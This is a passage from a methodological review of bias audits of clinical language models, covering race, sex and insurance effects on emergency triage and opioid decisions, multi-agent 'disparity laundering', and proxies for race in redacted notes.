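| Cases | Black version less urgent | White version less urgent | Difference (90% interval) | Significant at 0.05? | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11 | 9 | 2 points (−5.3 to 9.3) | No | Not shown |
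| 1,000 | 110 | 90 | 2 points (−0.3 to 4.3) | No | Yes |
| 4,000 | 440 | 360 | 2 points (0.8 to 3.2) | Yes | Yes |

The first audit is almost uninformative, because the true difference could be zero or nine points. The second gives good evidence that any average difference is below five points. The third shows that there is a small difference. If a report gave only the significance column, the first two audits would look the same and the third would look the most worrying.

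The equivalence margin is a clinical judgement, and a wide margin makes equivalence easy to show. The pain-management audit used a margin of one point on the ten-point pain scale, half the change that researchers consider important to a patient, and also reported tighter margins. For opioid decisions, it used ten percentage points. The audit couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points from its first six cases, so the researchers describe that result as "no detected difference, not proof of none".

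### Opposite effects that cancel

Both the signed test and the equivalence test concern the average effect, which can be zero even when the label matters in every case. Suppose the word "Black" raises the probability of level 3 from 0.3 to 0.4 in 500 cases and lowers it from 0.4 to 0.3 in another 500. The first group gives about 140 changes towards level 3 and 90 away from it, and the second gives the reverse, so the total is about 230 in each direction. When Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated opposing effects in 300 cases, the signed test detected an effect only 5 percent of the time.

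Such a model could leave Black patients with chest pain waiting too long and send those with headaches for needless scans. An auditor who suspects a pattern like this can best detect it by naming the groups of cases in advance and testing each group separately. Otherwise the auditor has to run each case many times to estimate the effect in that case. When the probabilities for the two versions of a case are near 0.3 and 0.4, this takes about 350 runs of each version.

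### Reading the scores directly

Those repeated runs estimate a probability that the model has often already computed. If the answer is a single token and the software reports token probabilities, the auditor can read the values, here 0.3 and 0.4, from one run of each version. This removes the sampling noise, and Miller recommends it wherever possible. The logit difference can also be read from one run of each version without sampling noise.

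Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, used scores in this way to test ClinicalBERT, an older model trained on hospital notes from MIMIC-III that predicts a missing word in a sentence. Soetan took 98 sentences from those notes, inserted each of eight combinations of race and sex, and compared the probability of words such as "agitated" for each combination with their probability for a white man. In one sentence, the missing word described how a patient reacted when staff tried to reposition them.

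"Agitated" became less likely for Black women and men but more likely for Hispanic and Asian men. If an auditor had combined all non-white patients into one group, these differences might have cancelled out. "Requested" and "agreed", which describe a patient taking an active part in care, became less likely for Black patients of both sexes.

Removing the sampling noise leaves other sources of error. The test statistics for "agitated" correspond to only nine sentences, so a different nine might have given another result. Soetan's abstract refers to 32 significant findings, but the tables list 17, with p-values as high as 0.050. Soetan reports that all 17 survived the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which is possible only if the correction left out the comparisons that weren't significant. The word lists allow up to 119 comparisons. If Soetan made all 119, only three findings would survive the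 correction, each a lower probability of "requested" or "agreed" for Black patients.

Soetan also compared the results with how often each word appears in the notes. "Refused" was about twice as common in Black patients' notes as in white patients', yet the model made it less likely for Black women. Soetan concludes that the model mostly creates such associations instead of copying them from its training data. The evidence is weak because overall word counts ignore the context in which staff used each word, and the calculation relies on all 32 findings.

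Scores are less useful for a model that reasons at length before it answers. The final probability depends on the reasoning the model generated in that run, so the auditor has to run the whole process repeatedly and average the results. The auditor also has to do this for a system that orders tests and reads the results before deciding, and for any hosted model whose provider withholds the scores.

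## What perturbation audits have found and why they disagree

Researchers who changed a patient's race, sex or insurance status in otherwise identical cases have reported widespread bias, no detectable bias, and bias in opposite directions. Much of this disagreement disappears when one compares the effect sizes, the decisions tested and the amount of chance variation.

### Race in emergency cases

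Omar, Soffer and colleagues reported the largest audit in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (*Nature Medicine*, April 2025). They took 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half invented, and wrote each in 32 versions that differed only in the description of the patient. Nine models answered questions about triage, tests, treatment and mental health assessment, producing over 1.7 million outputs.

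All nine models directed patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ more often towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a review that summarises the results. The review reports that LGBTQIA+ groups received mental health recommendations six to seven times as often as other groups. Patients labelled high-income got more recommendations for advanced imaging. These patterns survived correction for multiple comparisons, so the labels almost certainly had an effect, but statistical significance doesn't measure how many patients would receive different care.

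Wang and colleagues give a clearer idea of the size of the effect. They ran 120 real emergency cases from MIMIC-IV-ED through five open-weight models, took the median of five answers each time, and compared the Black and white versions. The ESI level differed in 6.2 to 10.6 percent of comparisons, depending on the model. For Llama 3.3 70B, the Black version was rated more urgent in 99 of the 110 pairs that differed. Phi-4 had the most even split, with the Black version rated more urgent in 63 of 89. The net shift towards greater urgency for the Black patient, after subtracting pairs where the white version was rated more urgent, was about 3 to 7 percent of comparisons.

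Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025) varied race and sex together in emergency triage and found that the models' outputs favored some combinations over others. Young and Matthews describe these preferences as emerging in specific clinical contexts, so any single average may be misleading.

### Sex in emergency triage

Young and Matthews tested five models at a temperature of zero on 9,346 pairs of triage cases, swapping the patient's sex and first name within each pair. The ESI level changed in 9.9 to 43.8 percent of pairs. They had decided in advance to attribute anything below 5 percent to chance, so they concluded that all five models were sensitive to sex.

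One condition in the audit gives better evidence about chance variation than that threshold does. Young and Matthews removed the name, age and sex from every case and made the pronouns neutral. By their description, the two versions in each pair differed in nothing else, so the model should have received the same text twice. Any changes in its output would then be random, unless the software missed some gendered words.

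| Model | Level changed after swapping sex and name | Level changed with name, age and sex hidden | Woman rated less urgent, for each time the man was |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

Young and Matthews read the third column as the effect of a remedy, and conclude that hiding the patient's identity made Nemotron's flip rate worse. A simpler explanation is that Nemotron's answers to these prompts vary greatly from run to run. If so, only Gemini and GPT-4.1 Nano clearly changed their answers more often after a swap than they would have by chance. This comparison is rough, because removing the patient's age might itself make a model's answers less stable. Young and Matthews directly measured how often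 answers change on repeated prompts only for Gemini, where 2 of 499 cases changed, and they ran that test through a different provider from the main one.

This objection does not account for DeepSeek's bias against women. Random changes would go in both directions about equally often and give a ratio near 1, but the 95 percent interval for DeepSeek's ratio runs from 1.90 to 2.44. When the patient's identity was hidden, the ratio fell to 1.00 although the flip rate barely changed. The formula for the flip rate predicts this pattern, because a real shift in a few percent of cases adds almost nothing to the rate when random changes already make it high.

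The range of 9.9 to 43.8 percent therefore mostly reflects differences in the models' stability, and the ratios are better evidence of bias. DeepSeek and Gemini tended to rate women as less urgent. GPT-4.1 Nano and Mistral showed no clear tendency in either direction, and Nemotron was slightly inclined to rate men as less urgent.

The bias was strongest for chest pain. DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent in 91 chest-pain pairs and the man in 10, and the corresponding ratio for Gemini was 4.83. The bias also varied with age. Gemini's ratio was 0.91 for patients under 45 and 2.13 for those aged 65 or over, while DeepSeek's peaked at 2.90 between 45 and 64. If the 58-year-old man with chest pain had been described as a woman, DeepSeek would have been unusually likely to lower the urgency. In human care, the sex gap in deaths after a heart attack is widest among younger patients, so the models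 don't simply reproduce that disparity.

Young and Matthews also tried to separate the effect of the name from that of the stated sex. For DeepSeek, the ratio was 1.57 when they changed only the stated sex and pronouns, and 1.02 when they replaced the name with another of the same sex and race. The stated sex therefore seems to account for much of DeepSeek's bias.

Changing only the sex or only the name did not make Gemini rate women as less urgent, and Young and Matthews infer that its bias arises only when both change. This inference is weak because they ran the single changes through one provider and compared the results with original answers from another. The switch in provider could also explain why changing the sex alone altered 19.2 percent of Gemini's urgency levels, more than changing both sex and name did.

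Young and Matthews report that an earlier French study, by Guerra-Adames and colleagues, found a bias in the same direction. Across more than 150,000 emergency admissions in Bordeaux, identical presentations received a less severe score about 2.1 percent more often when the patient was female. Young and Matthews's own results are not far from that figure in net terms, with about 1.7 percent of Gemini's pairs and 4.4 percent of DeepSeek's moving against women. They describe their effects as substantially larger, but they are comparing ratios with a percentage.

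### Pain ratings and opioids

In November 2026 the same two researchers published an audit with a largely null result, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*. It covers 24 configurations of 17 models, where a configuration is a model with particular settings, such as whether it reasons at length before answering. The models rated patients' pain and made decisions about opioids, and the researchers compared the answers for white men with those for seven other combinations of race and sex. They tested every configuration on six cases of their own, and 17 of the configurations on the 50 Q-Pain cases as well. None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study.

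The evidence for equal pain ratings is strong. The researchers ruled out a difference of more than one point on the ten-point scale in every comparison, and of more than a quarter of a point in 237 of the 238 comparisons that used Q-Pain.

The evidence is weaker for opioids. In the 238 Q-Pain comparisons of whether the model offered an opioid, the researchers could rule out a difference of ten percentage points in 229 but a difference of five points in only 170. Nine of the 17 configurations offered an opioid to the white man at least 95 percent of the time, which left little room for another patient to receive more. The reference answer in all 50 cases was to offer the drug at the low dose, so none of them tests how a model treats patients who should be refused it.

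Six differences remained significant under a less strict correction within a single configuration, and all favoured Black patients. In two of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered opioids to Black men and Black women about ten percentage points more often than to white men when it reasoned before answering. The other four were pain ratings 0.15 to 0.17 points higher for Black patients.

One apparent effect may have come from a single name. When names signalled identity, Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate the pain of every other group slightly above that of white men. Its average rating was 7.67 for Greg Baker and 7.77 for Todd Walsh, the other white man. The remaining names ranged from 7.73 to 7.83, so only Baker fell below them. If the researchers had used only Baker to represent white men, they might have reported a general bias in favour of women and minorities. They didn't formally test the difference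 between the names, so this explanation is plausible but not proven.

### Insurance status

Insurance status has received much less attention than race or sex. The most detailed figures come from Aljohani and colleagues, who added one line of context to 352 real paediatric emergency cases. They report results by insurance type for two models, Qwen2.5-7B and a version they trained further on triage cases. Both models gave identical answers on repeated runs, so the changes are unlikely to be due to chance.

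| Added line | Qwen2.5-7B: less urgent | Qwen2.5-7B: more urgent | Further-trained version: less urgent | Further-trained version: more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial insurance | 18.5% | 1.4% | 7.7% | 0.9% |
| Uninsured | 14.5% | 5.1% | 4.0% | 1.7% |
| English | 14.2% | 4.8% | 4.5% | 1.7% |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.0% | 3.7% | 1.7% |

Much of the apparent effect of insurance status on Qwen2.5-7B's answers is a reaction to an extra line in the prompt. Stating that a child was uninsured changed 19.6 percent of answers, but stating that the language was English, which should be irrelevant, changed 19.0 percent. Stating that a child was uninsured also lowered the urgency of 14.5 percent of cases. That result alone would suggest that the model puts uninsured children at risk, but stating that a child had commercial insurance lowered the urgency of even more cases.

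Comparing the two insurance lines with each other reverses the conclusion. In Qwen2.5-7B, the commercial insurance line moved a net 17.0 percent of cases towards less urgency and the uninsured line moved a net 9.4 percent, so the insured child fared worse. The further-trained version showed smaller effects in the same direction. Unlike the insurance lines, the two language lines had opposite net effects in Qwen2.5-7B, with the interpreter line raising urgency and the English line lowering it, but this contrast almost vanished after further training.

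These results come from children, and the prompt told the models to ignore insurance. Aljohani and colleagues don't report a significance test for the contrast between insured and uninsured children, and the totals don't show whether the two lines changed the same cases. They also didn't test Medicaid, the label an American hospital would most want to compare with private insurance.

*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* covers three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan. The researchers varied sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance while the models wrote teaching cases, made diagnoses, chose treatments and assessed patients' needs. Insurance was one of the main sources of bias, and education mattered less often. Qwen suggested transfers more often for uninsured patients and rated women as needing less pain medication. It's unclear whether more transfers help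 uninsured patients, because a transfer could take them to a better-equipped hospital or just move them out of the one they had reached.

Jarrett, Yun and colleagues (2026) judged changes in triage priority against patients' outcomes instead of counting every change. According to the pain-management audit's summary of their results, mentioning psychiatric history, homelessness, substance use, frequent visits or age led to harmful changes in priority, but mentioning race, language or insurance did not.

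These studies don't support the claim that models generally treat uninsured patients as less urgent. They don't settle whether insurance affects drug choice or specialist referral, where an association between coverage and care in the training text could matter more. Omar and colleagues' finding that richer patients get more imaging is a reason to test those decisions, since income and insurance are closely related.

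### Why the results differ

The audits of race agree on direction more than their headlines suggest. The results from Omar and colleagues and from Wang and colleagues, and the six surviving differences in the pain-management audit, all point towards more care or greater urgency for Black patients. The audits disagree mainly on whether the effect is large enough to detect.

The pain-management audit could easily have missed a net shift of about 3 to 7 percent, like the one in Wang and colleagues' triage cases, because it couldn't rule out a five-point difference in 68 of its 238 comparisons of opioid offers. The two results are therefore compatible, and the audit's null result is not good evidence that the triage result was a mistake.

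The tasks also differ in how much a demographic label can affect the answer. In the Q-Pain cases, the clinical case explained between 79 and 99 percent of the variation in a model's pain ratings, leaving little for the patient's identity to explain. Choosing between ESI triage levels 2 and 3 requires more judgement. The pain-management audit also cites FairMedQA, a set of 4,806 pairs of medical exam questions on which the accuracy of twelve models differed by 3 to 19 percentage points between demographic groups. A model that rates pain equally across groups may still triage patients or answer exam questions unequally.

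Audits can also disagree because they define a finding differently. Jarrett and colleagues looked for harmful changes in priority, whereas Omar and colleagues counted any consistent difference. A model that rated Black patients as slightly more urgent might pass the first test and fail the second.

Labels tend to have more effect than names, though the evidence in pain care is modest. Of the 17 configurations tested on the Q-Pain cases, 15 rated Black patients' pain higher on average than white patients' when race was given as a label, compared with 12 when it was implied by a name. The largest average difference was 0.15 points with labels and 0.08 with names. The models may respond more guardedly when race is stated, or they may not connect some names with race, but the researchers tested neither explanation.

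Model generation does not fully explain why the audits disagree, although older models did worse on pain. Q-Pain found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated combinations of race and gender differently. A later study by Cameron Young and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Gemini 40 real cases and found that race and sex affected neither pain ratings nor opioid recommendations. But the two studies also used different methods, so their different results may not come from the models. Newer models still show effects in triage, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the newer models in the pain-management audit, had some of the clearest racial differences in that audit, so a hospital shouldn't assume that a recent release has solved the problem.

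Finally, the researchers differed widely in how they accounted for chance. In the pain-management audit, changing the patient's identity altered answers more often than rerunning the same prompt did, but by a median of only half a percentage point.

Correction for multiple comparisons also affected the conclusions. The six differences that were significant after correction within a configuration were no longer significant after correction across all 1,386 comparisons. If the researchers had tested only DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, they would probably have reported a racial effect. Wang and colleagues applied no significance tests and relied on whether differences ran in the same direction across models. Neither approach is wrong, but comparing the studies' conclusions without comparing the effects is misleading.

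### How much the configuration matters

A model's settings can change its answers far more than a patient's race or sex does. In the pain-management audit, Gemma 3 12B recommended the high opioid dose for 6 percent of white men when run locally with its weights compressed to 4 bits. A provider's 16-bit copy of the model did so for 31 percent, and Llama 3.2 3B did so for 93 percent. The two copies of Gemma also differed in serving software and prompt format, so the precision of the weights may not explain the difference between them.

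The change in Gemma's dosing affected all groups about equally, and the researchers detected no change in its racial differences. A fairness test would therefore have missed it, even though giving a quarter more patients a high dose could be dangerous. An auditor needs to report each model's overall decisions as well as the differences between groups.

Reasoning also has no consistent effect. It raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's pain ratings by nearly 0.4 points on the Q-Pain cases and lowered Qwen3.6 35B's by about the same amount on the researchers' own six cases. In triage, when Young and Matthews asked their five models to work through each case step by step, the flip rate rose to between 47 and 64 percent in four of them. Gemini's stayed at 11.6 percent, but only because it now put 93 percent of cases at level 1, which would make it useless for triage.

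Instructions to be fair also had mixed results. When Young and Matthews told the models not to let demographics influence their judgement, Gemini's ratio of women to men rated less urgent fell from 1.34 to 1.10, while DeepSeek's barely changed, from 2.15 to 2.12. The flip rate rose from 12.7 to 34.3 percent for Mistral and from 9.9 to 38.1 percent for GPT-4.1 Nano. Young and Matthews suggest that the instruction drew attention to the patient's sex. The instruction may also have made the models less stable, and only repeated runs with the new prompt could distinguish these explanations.

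Further training helped one model, Qwen2.5-7B. After Aljohani and colleagues trained it on triage cases, the share of its answers that changed when any line was added fell from 16.0 to 5.3 percent. The trained model still raised the urgency of every case when they added that the child was having a seizure, so it hadn't simply learned to ignore new information.

Larger and more specialised models were not reliably better. The text version of MedGemma 27B, which Google built for medicine, kept its original answer in only 28 percent of cases after Aljohani and colleagues added a line about race or language. It did about as badly on a separate set of 245 handbook cases. An audit result therefore applies only to the model version, prompt and settings tested, and a hospital that changes any of them needs to repeat the test.

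### Teams of models

Developers increasingly combine several copies of a model into a team, hoping that discussion will correct individual mistakes. In *Disparity Laundering*, published in October 2026, Wang and colleagues tested whether discussion also corrects racial bias. Each team had five agents, all copies of one model. The agents first rated the case independently, then revised their answers over two rounds after seeing one another's. A final call to the model combined the five answers into one decision.

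Wang and colleagues used four structures to vary which answers each agent could see. In the first, every agent saw all the others' answers. In a ring, each agent saw only its two neighbours' answers, and in a chain, only those of the agent before it. In a hub, four agents communicated through the fifth. The researchers tested each structure with five models, making 20 combinations, and gave each combination the same 120 cases in three versions that differed only in the stated race.

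On average, all 20 gave the Black version the more urgent level, but the gaps were small, between 0.019 and 0.069 ESI levels. For the Qwen3 team in which everyone saw everyone, the final level was more urgent for the Black version in 23 of 360 pairs and for the white version in 6. The net difference is 17 pairs, or about one in 21, which gives a gap of 0.047 levels.

Discussion didn't reduce the gap, which averaged 0.044 levels across the 20 combinations in both the agents' independent answers and the final decisions. Wang and colleagues emphasise that every model had at least one structure that amplified its gap, but some of these increases are tiny. For example, the Qwen3 team above went from 0.044 to 0.047, well within the variation between repeated runs. The finding that the gap persisted is much better supported than the claim that some structures made it worse.

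The statistics are descriptive, with no significance tests. The 20 combinations share the same cases, and each model appears in four of them, so 20 results in the same direction are much weaker evidence than 20 independent ones would be. Still, the gap had the same direction in 57 of the 60 repeated runs and was zero in the other three, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the direction. The exact size of each gap remains uncertain. All the cases came from one hospital.

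Comparing accuracy would not have revealed the problem. Hospital staff's ESI levels were available for 60 of the cases, and the models missed them by about 0.7 to 1.0 levels on average. The average error for the Black and white versions differed by at most 0.044 levels in any combination. Most auditors would treat a difference that small as equal accuracy, yet it is as large as the average racial gap in urgency.

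### Why hiding race at the last step failed

Wang and colleagues removed race from the text the model read when making the final decision. This changed the gap by at most about 0.02 levels, sometimes widening it. The agents' own ratings already contained the gap by that stage.

One of their cases shows how this happens. A 47-year-old man had a fever two days after a procedure and had once survived a sudden cardiac arrest. When the text described him as white, all five agents chose level 3. When it described him as Black, three chose level 2, and the other two switched from level 3 to level 2 after seeing the other agents' answers. The final decisions were level 3 for the white version and level 2 for the Black one. The last step received five matching answers each time, so removing the word "Black" from the case text made no difference.

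A reviewer who saw only one version would see a unanimous team and a defensible decision. Wang and colleagues call this "disparity laundering". Reading the agents' written reasons would not have helped either, because in a follow-up test none of the reasons given for the differing decisions mentioned race.

Other late corrections also failed. Telling the model at the final step to ignore demographics had little effect. Telling every agent, as well as the final step, to set aside stereotypes widened the gap in 17 of the 20 combinations. For Phi-4, the average gap rose from 0.033 to 0.078 levels.

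The simplest solution is to remove race from the text before any agent reads it. The agents then receive identical cases, so a stated label can't produce a gap. Accuracy stayed within 0.04 levels of the original team's. Wang and colleagues prefer to describe the patient differently to each agent, for example as Black, white or Hispanic, and let the agents discuss the case. When all the agents could see one another's answers, this method reduced the gap between the agents who saw the Black and white versions by 67 to 94 percent. In the chain, it widened the gap for three of the five models.

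They argue that this method could still be useful when race can be detected from proxies after the label is removed, but they didn't test this. The final step in their experiment also used a text without race and produced only one decision per patient, so the result shows that the agents came to agree but doesn't show that the team would treat two real patients equally.

### What a single-model test can't certify

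Testing one copy of a model predicted the direction of the racial gap in all 20 teams, which makes it a useful early warning, but it didn't predict the gap's size. In the chain, Mistral's gap shrank from 0.086 levels in the independent answers to 0.053 in the final decision, while Qwen3's grew from 0.033 to 0.064. Even a team that combined different models, with one agent from each of the five families, rated the Black version as more urgent in all three runs, by an average of 0.017 levels.

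A model can also show no disparity when tested alone but show one during discussion with other agents. Qwen3 showed no sex disparity when it answered independently. In the first round of discussion in the hub structure, its recommendations for scans changed unequally for men and women in ten cases, all in favour of men. The final decisions showed no sex disparity. The first-round result is exploratory because Wang and colleagues selected the ten cases for having changed. It would matter most if staff could see the agents' intermediate recommendations and order scans based on them.

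To test a deployed team, an auditor therefore has to run the whole system on each version of the patient and compare the final decisions, along with any earlier output that staff might act on. For the man with chest pain, the auditor would run the full discussion once with "Black" and once with "white", then repeat both to measure how much the results vary by chance. If the hospital later adds an agent, replaces a model or changes which agents can see each other's answers, the earlier result can no longer be relied on.

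## Testing for proxies when the attribute is not stated

Wang and colleagues closed the racial gap in their teams by deleting race before any agent read the case, but they didn't test whether proxies could bring the gap back. A hospital that deletes race, sex or insurance status from its notes faces the same uncertainty. Deletion removes the effect of the stated label, but it also removes the word an auditor would swap in an ordinary perturbation test. Any remaining reliance comes through proxies, such as a postcode, a diagnosis or the way a nurse describes the family, so the auditor has to test those directly.

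### Race in redacted notes

Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Write It Like You See It* that classifiers can predict a patient's race from clinical notes even after explicit mentions of race are removed. They used nursing notes on about 28,000 patients from MIMIC-III and 30,000 from Columbia University Medical Center, whose self-reported race was Black or white. They deleted words such as "African-American", "Creole" and "Caucasian" from both sets, and also deleted neighbourhoods, area codes and hospitals that hinted at race from the Columbia notes. The best classifier trained on the remaining words reached an AUROC of 0.83 on the MIMIC-III notes and 0.78 on the Columbia notes.

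Some clues to race were medical conditions that are more common in Black patients, such as sickle cell disease, asthma and high blood pressure. Others were religious or national terms, such as "Baptist", "kosher" and "Russian". The most worrying were "reddened", "pale" and "bruising", which pointed to white patients. Nurses should record these signs in everyone but may be missing them on darker skin. When the researchers deleted the 25 most predictive words for each race from the Boston notes, the AUROC fell only to 0.73, so a longer list of banned words wouldn't have solved the problem.

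Adam and colleagues also asked 42 physicians to guess the patient's race from ten redacted notes. The physicians were right 54 percent of the time and called about three quarters of their answers complete guesses. The researchers had picked four notes that their model got right, four that it got wrong and two that it was unsure about, so the model did no better than chance on these notes either. The test therefore doesn't show that the model can infer more from a note than a doctor can. But it is a good reason not to rely on a clinician to notice that a note reveals a patient's race.

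To test whether the information about race left in redacted notes could do harm, the researchers ran a simulation with real notes and an invented treatment. They assigned the treatment to eligible white patients more often than to eligible Black patients, then trained a model on those decisions with only the redacted notes and eligibility as inputs. A 10-point bias in the training decisions led to a gap of about 3 points in the model's recommendations, and a 30-point bias led to a gap of nearly 10. The model reproduced only part of the bias, probably because it couldn't infer race perfectly.

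Later research has extended the finding to models that nobody trained to detect race. For example, the internal component that Ahsan and Wallace found in gemma-2-9B separated Black from white patients, although few notes mentioned race.

### The limits of de-identification

De-identifying records does not prevent this. The Safe Harbor provision of HIPAA, the American health privacy law, allows an organisation to share notes once it has removed 18 categories of identifier that could reveal who a patient is, such as names and full addresses. Race, sex and type of insurance are not among them. The records that Young and Matthews used met the standard and still had fields for race and sex.

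In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much information about patients remains in notes after de-identification. They ran a standard de-identification program on 222,949 notes from NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, and trained a small language model to predict six facts about each patient or note. The model identified sex with over 99.7 percent accuracy, which is unsurprising if the notes kept their pronouns. It also beat chance on insurance type (public or private) and on whether the patient lived in a richer or poorer area, even with only 1,000 training examples.

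The AUROC for predicting the patient's borough was 0.83 with the original notes, 0.78 after de-identification and still 0.59 with the diagnosis alone. Some of this signal could remain even if an editor deleted every hobby and family detail, because illness varies between neighbourhoods. Jiang and colleagues didn't try to predict race, but borough and income are both associated with it in New York.

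### A procedure for testing proxies

An auditor can turn these findings into a test with five steps:

1. Train a classifier to predict the attribute from the redacted input, and check it on patients it hasn't seen.
2. List candidate proxies, starting with the words and fields that the classifier relies on most.
3. Change one proxy at a time in otherwise identical cases, with enough repeats to measure chance variation.
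4. Count how often each proxy occurs in each group among patients with similar clinical need.
5. Multiply the proxy's effect on the model by the difference in how often it occurs.

A high initial AUROC shows that the information is available, but not that the medical model uses it. A low AUROC is only weak evidence that the information is missing. An earlier attempt to predict race from MIMIC notes reached only 0.62, which Adam and colleagues attribute to its grouping all non-white patients together.

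The classifier will also miss proxies that never appear in its training notes, so the list needs suggestions from clinicians and from research on access to care. The hospital itself is a possible proxy that is easy to overlook. Hanchate, Paasche-Orlow and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Race/Ethnicity With Emergency Department Destination of Emergency Medical Services Transport*, used data on 864,750 Medicare enrollees to compare patients living in the same postcode. Ambulances took 61.3 percent of white patients to the most common emergency department for their area, and the share was 5.3 points lower for Black patients. A hospital's name can therefore help predict race even among patients with the same postcode.

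Finding patients with similar need is the hardest part. Auditors often use the recorded ESI level, but *Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage* (Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to distrust it. Across 249,829 visits to seven emergency departments, Black and Hispanic patients tended to receive less urgent levels than white patients, yet physicians evaluated them more intensively for the same chief symptoms. A Black patient and a white patient both recorded as level 3 may therefore not be equally ill. Auditors can make the comparison more reliable by also matching patients on complaint, vital signs and test results.

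### Arrival by ambulance

Zhang carried out much of this procedure in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (January 2026). Zhang drew up 32 proxies from the research literature and ChatGPT's suggestions, including insurance, neighbourhood income, missed appointments and time of arrival. For each proxy, Zhang wrote a "positive" sentence likely to make the patient seem less urgent and a "negative" sentence likely to make the patient seem more urgent. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini then assigned an ESI level to 220 real emergency visits from a public sample of MIMIC, with each of these sentences and in a default version with neither.

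| Condition | Content of the sentence about arrival |
|---|---|
| Default | None |
| Positive | Came by private car and had noticed his symptoms quickly |
| Negative | Came by ambulance and had been held up in finding transport |

The rest of the prompt gave the patient's age, sex, race, complaint, vital signs and pain score. It also instructed the model to apply only standard ESI principles and not to assume anything the prompt didn't state.

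For three quarters of the proxies, the positive and negative sentences led to significantly different average levels. Some of these proxies, including ambulance arrival, made patients seem more urgent. Some other proxies shifted the level in the same direction with either sentence, and a few had little effect. Zhang infers from the same-direction shifts that the model reacts to certain words without understanding them. A simpler possibility is that it reacts to any extra sentence, as Qwen2.5-7B did when Aljohani and colleagues added a line about speaking English. Testing an irrelevant sentence as a further control would have distinguished between the two explanations.

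Zhang also found that, among patients with the same recorded ESI level, white patients were significantly more likely than Black patients to arrive by ambulance. A model that treats ambulance arrival as a sign of severity will therefore tend to rate white patients as more urgent than equally ill Black patients. If staff underrated the urgency of Black patients, as the results from Joseph and colleagues suggest, Black patients at each recorded level would be sicker than white patients and should have needed ambulances more. The gap in ambulance use between patients with equal need could then be larger than the one Zhang found.

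The evidence about the model is weaker because the two sentences differ in more than the vehicle. In one, the patient recognised his symptoms promptly, while in the other he was delayed, which can matter clinically. Testing all four combinations of car or ambulance with prompt or delayed arrival would isolate the effect of the ambulance. Race was also stated in every prompt, so the study doesn't show how the model treats a note with race redacted. Race was constant for each patient, though, so it can't explain the shifts. Because the prompts gave only vital signs and a short complaint as clinical information, the model may have given the added sentence more weight than it would in a full note.

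### From a proxy's effect to a gap between groups

Suppose that at equal need 50 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B arrive by ambulance, and that ambulance arrival makes the model's rating 0.3 ESI levels more urgent. If *p* is the share of a group with the proxy and *d* is the proxy's effect, then

gap = (*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>) × *d* = (0.5 − 0.4) × 0.3 = 0.03 levels

In 1,000 patients from each group, this is equivalent to moving 30 more people in group A up by one level. A race swap would show no difference, because the patient still arrives by the same means after the swap. The gap is about as large as the ones Wang and colleagues measured from a stated label, but the label made Black patients seem more urgent, while the ambulance effect would favour white patients. In a model with both effects, a comparison of real groups might show almost no difference.

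Estimating the two parts separately also takes fewer patients. If ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 0.7 levels, detecting a gap of 0.03 directly would take about 8,500 patients per group. Detecting a 10-percentage-point difference in ambulance use takes about 400 per group. The auditor can measure the model's reaction by running the same cases repeatedly.

When the gap in ambulance use varies with severity, the auditor should do the multiplication separately for each level of need and then average the results, weighting each by the number of patients at that level.

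### Insurance and neighbourhood

Insurance status needs two tests because it is both an attribute and a proxy for race and income. The first test swaps one type of insurance for another, such as Medicaid for private insurance. The second uses the multiplication above. People on low incomes are more likely to have Medicaid or no insurance, and so are Black and Hispanic Americans compared with white Americans. If a hospital deletes race from its records but keeps the insurance field, the records therefore still contain some information about race.

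Wong (2026), in *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three models the same description of a two-week headache with blurred vision and morning nausea, and varied an added sentence about the patient's circumstances. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the patient to the emergency room in 63 percent of runs when the patient had private insurance and in 100 percent when the patient was uninsured. Gemini 3.5 Flash's rate ranged from 23 percent for a patient in one of the "nicer postcodes" to 73 percent for one who was uninsured or lived in public housing. Aljohani and colleagues also found that insured children were rated less urgent than uninsured ones.

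Suppose that 15 percent of Black patients and 10 percent of white patients were uninsured and everyone else had private insurance. Given its 37-point difference, Claude would then send Black patients to the emergency room 1.85 percentage points more often, even with no mention of race. The 37-point figure is rough because Wong used 30 runs per sentence. The privately insured patient also had a job in finance, so an auditor who wants to know whether the model responds to insurance or to income should vary the two separately.

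Wong also tested a much fainter signal by adding only a ZIP code from a rich or a poor area. Across six pairs of ZIP codes, Gemini recommended the emergency room in 75.1 percent of runs for the poorer areas and 63.7 percent for the richer ones, and the rate was higher for the poorer area in every pair. None of its explanations mentioned income or location. The ZIP codes may also have signalled race, because Wong didn't control for each area's racial composition.

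Claude and GPT-5.4-mini showed no reliable effect, and Wong concludes that they act on stated circumstances but not on a ZIP code. The published statistics don't support this well. Claude's rates for rich and poor areas differed by 0.1 points with a p-value of 0.31, which, with 480 runs for each, is possible only if Claude gave almost every patient the same advice. The figures for GPT-5.4-mini imply nearly the same thing. Because neither model's advice varied much, this case was a weak test for a ZIP-code effect, and a more borderline case is needed to settle the question.

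### Language, dialect and the patient's own words

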